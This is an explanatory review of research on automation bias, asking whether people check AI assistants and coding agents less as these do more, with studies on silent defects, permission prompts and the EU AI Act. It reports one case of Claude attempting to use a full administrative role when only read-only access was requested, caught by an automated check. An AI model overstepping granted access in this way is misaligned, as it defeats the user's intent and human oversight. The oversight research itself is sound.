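The attention explanation is best supported for monitoring tasks, because removing the other tasks eliminated nearly all of the missed failures. It is incomplete for diagnoses, because people follow wrong advice even without a competing task, and interruptions did not make the prescribing errors more common. The effort explanation could account for those cases, but the direct evidence for it is mixed.

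Learned carelessness looks more plausible here than in the experiment on error-free runs, provided that people learn about each function separately. Broad trust in the machine looks less plausible. Experiments disagree about the effect of responsibility. Accountability helped students who could check by glancing at the same screen, but did little for pilots or for people who had to open many pages about job applicants. It may work only where checking takes little effort, but nobody has tested that.

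None of these experiments explains why checking varies so much between samples. Students in the experiment by Bahner and colleagues opened far fewer of the necessary readings than those in the four-group experiment, although both samples studied engineering, used versions of the same simulation and were told to check.

### What could pass for an effect of more automation?

Several of these factors can change along with the degree of automation, and an experimenter who overlooks this could blame the wrong one.

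The effort required is the most likely cause of changes in checking. In the virtual reality experiment, for example, this effort changed along with the aid, because only people with the less automated aid already needed the readings for their diagnosis. Kupfer and colleagues describe the difference in the hiring experiment as one of display detail, but it could equally count as a difference in the degree of automation. An overall score combines more of the data for the user than three separate ratings do, so it is arguably a higher level of information analysis.

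A more automated aid frees time that operators can spend on checking or on a side task. Two laboratories could therefore compare the same aids and reach opposite conclusions about whether more automation reduces checking, just because one of them added a side task.

Training matters in a similar way. Suppose everyone in an experiment practises with wrong diagnoses, and the more automated aid later gives a correct diagnosis but a wrong recommendation. People whose aid only diagnoses can't encounter this failure, and people with the more automated aid haven't been trained to look for it. The second group would make more commission errors, but the cause would be a gap in their training, which another practice session might close.

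Accountability is easier to hold constant in a laboratory, where everyone reads the same instructions, than in a workplace. A hospital that installs software to order treatments as well as suggest them may also start judging its doctors by how many patients they see. If the doctors then check the software less, comparing the hospital before and after the change could not separate the effect of the software from that of the new way of judging doctors.

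## Do people check AI assistants and agents less as these do more of the work?

AI systems built on large language models can answer a question, recommend an action or work alone for hours. One product often does all of these, so it would be a good way to test whether people check an aid less as it does more. Most experiments have only tested whether people follow wrong AI advice at one fixed degree of automation. The few experiments that compared degrees did not record both what people checked and which errors they let through.

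### Where AI systems fit on the ordering

Programming has examples of the whole range. Ziadeh and Knoche (2025), in *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks*, reprint a ten-level version of Sheridan and Verplank's scale, which supplies the numbers in the last column:

| What the AI system does | Example | Type of support | Level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers a question | Explains why a program crashes | Information analysis | 1 |
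| Recommends an action | Suggests one fix, which the programmer makes | Action selection | 4 |
| Prepares an action | Makes the fix once the programmer approves it | Action implementation | 5 |
| Acts unless interrupted | Makes the fix and reports it afterwards | Action implementation, at a higher level | 7 |

An agent is a system that can carry out a series of actions by itself, whether or not it waits for approval. At level 6, which the table leaves out, the person has a limited time to veto each action. The more automated aid in the experiment by Lorenz and colleagues was at this level. An agent at level 7 goes on to its next step without waiting.

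The ordering suits a single recommendation better than it suits an agent, partly because an agent's level can change from minute to minute. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, can answer a question, present a plan for approval, request permission for one command and run the next without it. Users can also switch modes with a keystroke. People who let the agent work freely have usually chosen to, so they may differ in other ways from people who approve every step.

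An agent's errors are also harder to define. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a case in which someone asked Claude to set up read-only access to billing data, and Claude tried to use a role with full administrative control before an automated check stopped it. The role would have given access to the billing data, so a person who checked only whether the access worked would have found nothing wrong.

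In the life-support simulation, each diagnosis had a short list of readings to check. No such list exists for a program that an agent has written in a hundred steps, so anyone measuring verification has to work out what would have exposed each error.

### Checking code without a list

In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) asked 36 people to complete six short Python tasks each with a coding agent that edited the file directly. In two tasks the agent's code was correct, in two it had a planted defect that made the built-in tests fail, and in two it had a planted silent defect, which the tests did not catch. The researchers had told everyone that the tests covered only basic functions.

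Participants fixed 28 of the 71 silent defects with a recorded outcome (39%). The researchers traced where each attempt ended:

| What the participant did | Tasks |
|---|---|
| Ran only the required tests | 6 |
| Checked further, but without a particular risk in mind | 23 |
| Checked for a plausible problem that wasn't the defect | 5 |
| Produced evidence of the defect but didn't recognise it | 5 |
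| Recognised the defect but didn't manage to fix it | 4 |
| Fixed the defect | 28 |

In one task, for example, the program had to add up a customer's charges, and the agent's code ignored refunds. Testing a charge followed by an equal refund would have revealed the error, because the balance should then be zero. Rerunning the example supplied with the task or testing a cancelled charge would not have revealed it.

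Participants missed 43 defects. In 34 of these cases they never produced any evidence of the defect, although in 28 of the 34 they had done some checking beyond the required tests. Unlike the students in the life-support simulation, these programmers mostly didn't know what to look for, so telling them to check more would probably have helped little.

Results from the second half of the session support this. After the first three tasks, participants saw how their solutions had performed. They then did extra checks about as often as before (91% of silent-defect tasks, compared with 92%), but fixed 51% of the defects, up from 28%. More of their checks seem to have been aimed at the right thing, although practice may explain part of the improvement.

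Participants were confident in their work whether or not they fixed the defect. They rated their confidence 4 or 5 out of 5 for 34 of the 43 faulty solutions. They spent longer on the tasks where they fixed the defect (10.8 minutes compared with 5.8), but some of that time must have gone into the repair.

A visible failure may have briefly made people more careful. They fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came right after a task with failing tests, but only 1 of 11 when a task with correct code came in between. Those 11 tasks came from only six people, so this is weak evidence that one success undoes the effect of a failure.

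Everyone in this experiment worked with an agent that changed the code itself. The experiment didn't test people working without an agent or with one that only suggested code, so it can't show whether this degree of automation made people miss more defects.

### Wrong advice at a fixed degree of automation

In pathology, checking often means doing the work again. Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026), in *Stuck on Suggestions*, asked 28 pathology experts to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 tissue images. They first worked alone, then repeated the task two weeks later with an AI system's estimates. They had a time limit for half of the images. An estimate counted as correct if it was on the right side of 25%, the minimum for a common method of DNA sequencing.

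In about 7% of the estimates made with AI, an expert who had been right without it switched to the wrong side after seeing a wrong AI estimate. This understates how often wrong advice misled people, because the total also includes estimates for images on which the AI was right. If the AI had been on the wrong side for 4 of the 20 images, 7% of all estimates would be 35% of the estimates for those four. Time pressure made the errors larger but not more frequent.

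Pathologists vary a great deal in these estimates, and the experts did not repeat any images without AI, so the experiment can't show how many of them would have changed sides anyway. Some of the errors may also have come from a sensible use of advice. On average, the experts gave the AI's estimate nearly as much weight as their own first one. Rosbach and colleagues interpret this as anchoring, or too much attachment to a number one has been shown, but they also note that it is generally rational to give well-intentioned, independent advice a weight of half. For example, an expert who averaged a first estimate of 30% with an AI estimate of 16% would arrive at 23%, which would count as automation bias if the true figure was 28%.

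Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin's *What is Human in Judgment* (2026) tested whether future army officers are easier to mislead than other people. It compared 236 cadets at West Point, the US military academy, with 702 members of the public of similar age and education from nine countries. Each person classified ten aircraft as friendly or hostile. In most trials they then received advice from an AI system or a human analyst and could change their answer. The advice was always a recommendation, so the degree of automation was again fixed.

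Cadets followed wrong AI advice in 3.9% of trials, and members of the public did so in 9.0%. The number of trials implies that these percentages are of all trials, including those where the advice was right. In a regression restricted to trials with wrong advice, the predicted rates were 8.3% for cadets and 18.2% for the public, so the cadets' rate was still less than half the public's.

The researchers think military education and training in AI may explain the difference, but the two groups also differed in skill. Cadets classified 77% of the practice aircraft correctly and the public 52%, close to the 50% expected from guessing. People who are guessing have good reason to take advice. The cadets' advantage remained after the researchers adjusted for practice scores, but the researchers had also surveyed the public in 2022 and the cadets in 2025, when AI tools were much more familiar.

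It's also unclear whether the errors had much to do with automation, because cadets changed their answers about as often after recommendations from an AI (6.5%) as after those from a human analyst (6.1%). The experiment didn't record what people looked at before they decided, so it didn't measure how carefully they checked the advice.

A larger experiment provides some support for the explanation that people save effort. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review of evidence for policymakers, describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people labelled data with the help of AI suggestions. People corrected fewer wrong suggestions when correcting took extra work, as did those with a more favourable attitude to AI. But the extra work was in correcting suggestions rather than checking them, so some people may have noticed an error and left it.

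The same review says that "there is evidence of automation bias when users perform high-automation tasks". This claims only that the bias occurs in such tasks, not that it is stronger there, so it does not support the prediction about the degree of automation. The sentence also covers AI-assisted decisions, and it cites four studies: Dratsch and colleagues on AI suggestions in mammography, Qazi and colleagues on physicians who reason with a language model, Kücking and colleagues on AI decision support, and Ohde and colleagues on the burden of reviewing generated text. None of their titles describes a comparison between degrees of automation.

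Ziadeh and Knoche point out that even studies of level 4 systems, which recommend one option, disagree on whether experts show automation bias at all. With that much variation within one level, comparing a study of an assistant with a separate study of an agent would reveal little.

### An assistant and an agent compared

Chen, Talwalkar and colleagues (2025), in *Code with Me or for Me*, varied the degree of automation. Twenty students spent 40 minutes programming with GitHub Copilot, an assistant that suggests code and answers questions, and another 40 minutes with OpenHands, an agent that edits files and runs programs itself. Each student had the same type of task both times, and the order was random.

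| | Assistant | Agent |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks completed correctly | 25% | 60% |
| Student's own time on a correct solution | 25.1 minutes | 12.5 minutes |
| Total time, including the agent's work | 25.1 minutes | 27.9 minutes |

These results match the first half of the lumberjack effect, which is that more automation improves routine performance. The times are less certain than the completion rates because they cover only correct solutions, probably from about five students with the assistant and twelve with the agent.

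Chen and colleagues did not measure verification, but their recordings suggest that it changed. With the assistant, students always ran the code themselves to see whether it worked. With the agent, they tended to ask it to run the code, show its changes and explain them, and only occasionally ran anything themselves. Even if they checked no less often with the agent, their checks were less independent because much of their information came from the agent itself.

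Just over half of the students (55%) said they understood the assistant's output better than the agent's, though the overall preference was not statistically significant (p = 0.07). That would fit the idea that people understand work less well when they no longer do it themselves. But all the students used Copilot every week and none had used a coding agent before, so some of the difference may have come from unfamiliarity with agents.

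The experiment can't show whether the agent led to more commission errors. Students who didn't complete a task correctly might have accepted a wrong suggestion or might just not have finished. The researchers also didn't plant any errors. A stronger test would compare four versions of one AI system: one that explains a bug, one that suggests a fix, one that makes the fix after approval, and one that makes the fix and reports back. Each version would make the same mistake, and the researchers would record which files and test results people looked at before accepting the work.

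There is also some evidence that people get worse at working without AI after using it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites an observational study in which clinicians' ability to detect tumours unaided was about 6% lower after three months with AI support. The study compares clinicians before and after they had AI, so it doesn't show whether the decline is larger with more highly automated aids.

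### Approving each step or a whole plan

An agent that waits for approval can ask about every action or present a plan and ask once. Anthropic reports that Claude Code users reject 3% of requests to approve single actions but 39% of plans. Anthropic's earlier article *How we built Claude Code auto mode* put the approval rate for single actions at 93% and warned of "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve.

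People may well think harder about a plan than about a single command, but these observations of ordinary use don't establish that, because a plan also gives people more to disagree with. A user might reject a plan because they want a different design, whereas most single commands are harmless and should be approved.

The two rates also cover different amounts of work. Suppose a job involves 16 permission prompts and the user has a 3% chance of rejecting each one, independently of the others. The chance of at least one rejection is

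1 − 0.97¹⁶ = 39%,

the same as for a plan. With 30 prompts it would be 60%. So the figures are compatible with people objecting to step-by-step work as often as they object to plans, or more often. What they can't show is whether people object to the right things.

Anthropic tested this for single actions. A research company hired 1,053 professional testers to program in a test environment and replaced one permission prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Of the testers, 143 (13.6%) rejected it. About 17% rejected it when it appeared early in a session, but about 5% did when it appeared after 50 or more prompts.

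So 86% of the testers made a commission error, compared with 36% of the students who had the most automated aid in the four-group experiment. But the testers had less reason to be careful, because they weren't working on their own code and had nothing to lose. Anthropic also had an interest in the result, because it published the test to justify replacing these prompts with an automated check, which blocked 89% of the same commands.

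Learned carelessness would produce this decline over a session, but the Berlin researchers found no such decline over twenty correct diagnoses. The pace of the work may explain the difference. A fault in the life-support simulation came every few minutes and took some effort to resolve, while a permission prompt can appear many times an hour and takes one keystroke. The decline could also reflect which testers reached 50 prompts, if they had been approving fastest all along.

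Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user hadn't asked for occurred in 6.3% of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with the automated check. A second machine did the checking in the automated sessions, so their lower rate isn't evidence about how people check. Users had also chosen which mode to use. Anthropic concedes that the automated check is "arguably a regression" for people who do review every action carefully.

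Since August 2026, the automated check has been the default in new Claude Code sessions for individual and team subscribers who haven't chosen another setting, so many people will work with a more automated agent without having decided to.

### Less monitoring, or monitoring by exception?

Users were already moving in this direction before the default changed. An Anthropic study from February 2026 compared new and experienced users of Claude Code. According to Blockchain News, new users let the agent act without any approvals in roughly 20% of sessions, while users with 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more, in about 9% of turns compared with 5%. The Decoder read the same data as showing that experienced users don't intervene much more often.

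These figures could mean that people monitor less as they get used to the agent, or that they monitor by exception, leaving routine steps alone and stepping in when something looks wrong. The rise in interruptions seems to favour monitoring by exception, but it could also be a side effect of removing permission prompts, since users who can't reject an action at a prompt can only object by interrupting.

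In an invented example, a new user rejects 6 actions at prompts and interrupts 5 times in 100 turns. Later, the same user turns the prompts off and interrupts 9 times in 100 turns. Interruptions have nearly doubled, but total objections, counting both rejections and interruptions, have fallen from 11 to 9.

The change may not reflect growing trust either. At the time, Claude Code required approval for each action unless the user changed the setting, so some of the shift may come from people adjusting the product to suit a preference they already had, as the study's text in The Greek Courier's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) acknowledges. People who complete 750 sessions are also unlikely to be typical of those who try the product once.

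Planted errors could help show whether people monitor by exception or have stopped monitoring. People who monitor by exception should catch errors that produce a visible sign and miss silent ones, while people who have stopped monitoring should miss many of both. The coding experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues fits monitoring by exception, since participants readily noticed a defect when tests failed but missed most of the silent defects. In the researchers' earlier interviews with 12 regular AI users, one said they didn't look at much of an agent's work unless it had stopped working, and another watched YouTube while the agent worked.

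By Moray and Inagaki's argument, this can be a sensible use of attention if errors are rare or easy to undo. But it depends on errors giving some sign, and the silent defects in the coding experiment gave none. One wrong assumption in an agent's polished, working code is the hardest kind of error to catch for someone who waits for a sign of trouble.

### Automation bias in the EU AI Act

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk AI systems and mentions automation bias by name, as *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025) explains. Providers must supply these systems in a way that enables overseers to remain aware that they may rely on the output automatically or too much, particularly when the system provides information or recommendations for human decisions. Overseers must also be able to override or stop the system.

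The Act has been in force since 2024, but its obligations take effect in stages, so a particular provider has to comply with Article 14 only from a later date.

The wording assumes that people who know about automation bias will be less prone to it. The flight task gives this a little support, since students followed fewer wrong directives after the experimenters explained the problem, though they still followed many. The cadets' results might also support it, if their training explains those results. But the programmers who missed silent defects had been told that passing the tests didn't prove the code correct, and most of them were still confident in faulty code. One of Dissanayake and colleagues' interviewees knowingly accepted work without evaluating it and said, "I do not think it is an awareness problem".

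Awareness also doesn't tell anyone what to check. A programmer who knows all about automation bias still has to think of testing a refund.

Article 14 emphasises systems that provide information and recommendations, though it also covers systems that act. This emphasis is surprising if people check less as a system does more, because the concern should then be greatest for systems that also act. It would make sense if the drafters had in mind software that scores job applicants or flags tumours, rather than an agent that requests approval dozens of times a day.

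The European Parliament had been more doubtful about oversight in general. In a passage quoted by *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, it noted that relying on a person to correct an AI system "is not feasible in all cases", and it called for training and safety by design. Dissanayake and colleagues suggest a design, which they have not tested, in which the interface shows the programmer which requirements the passing tests left unchecked, such as refunds.
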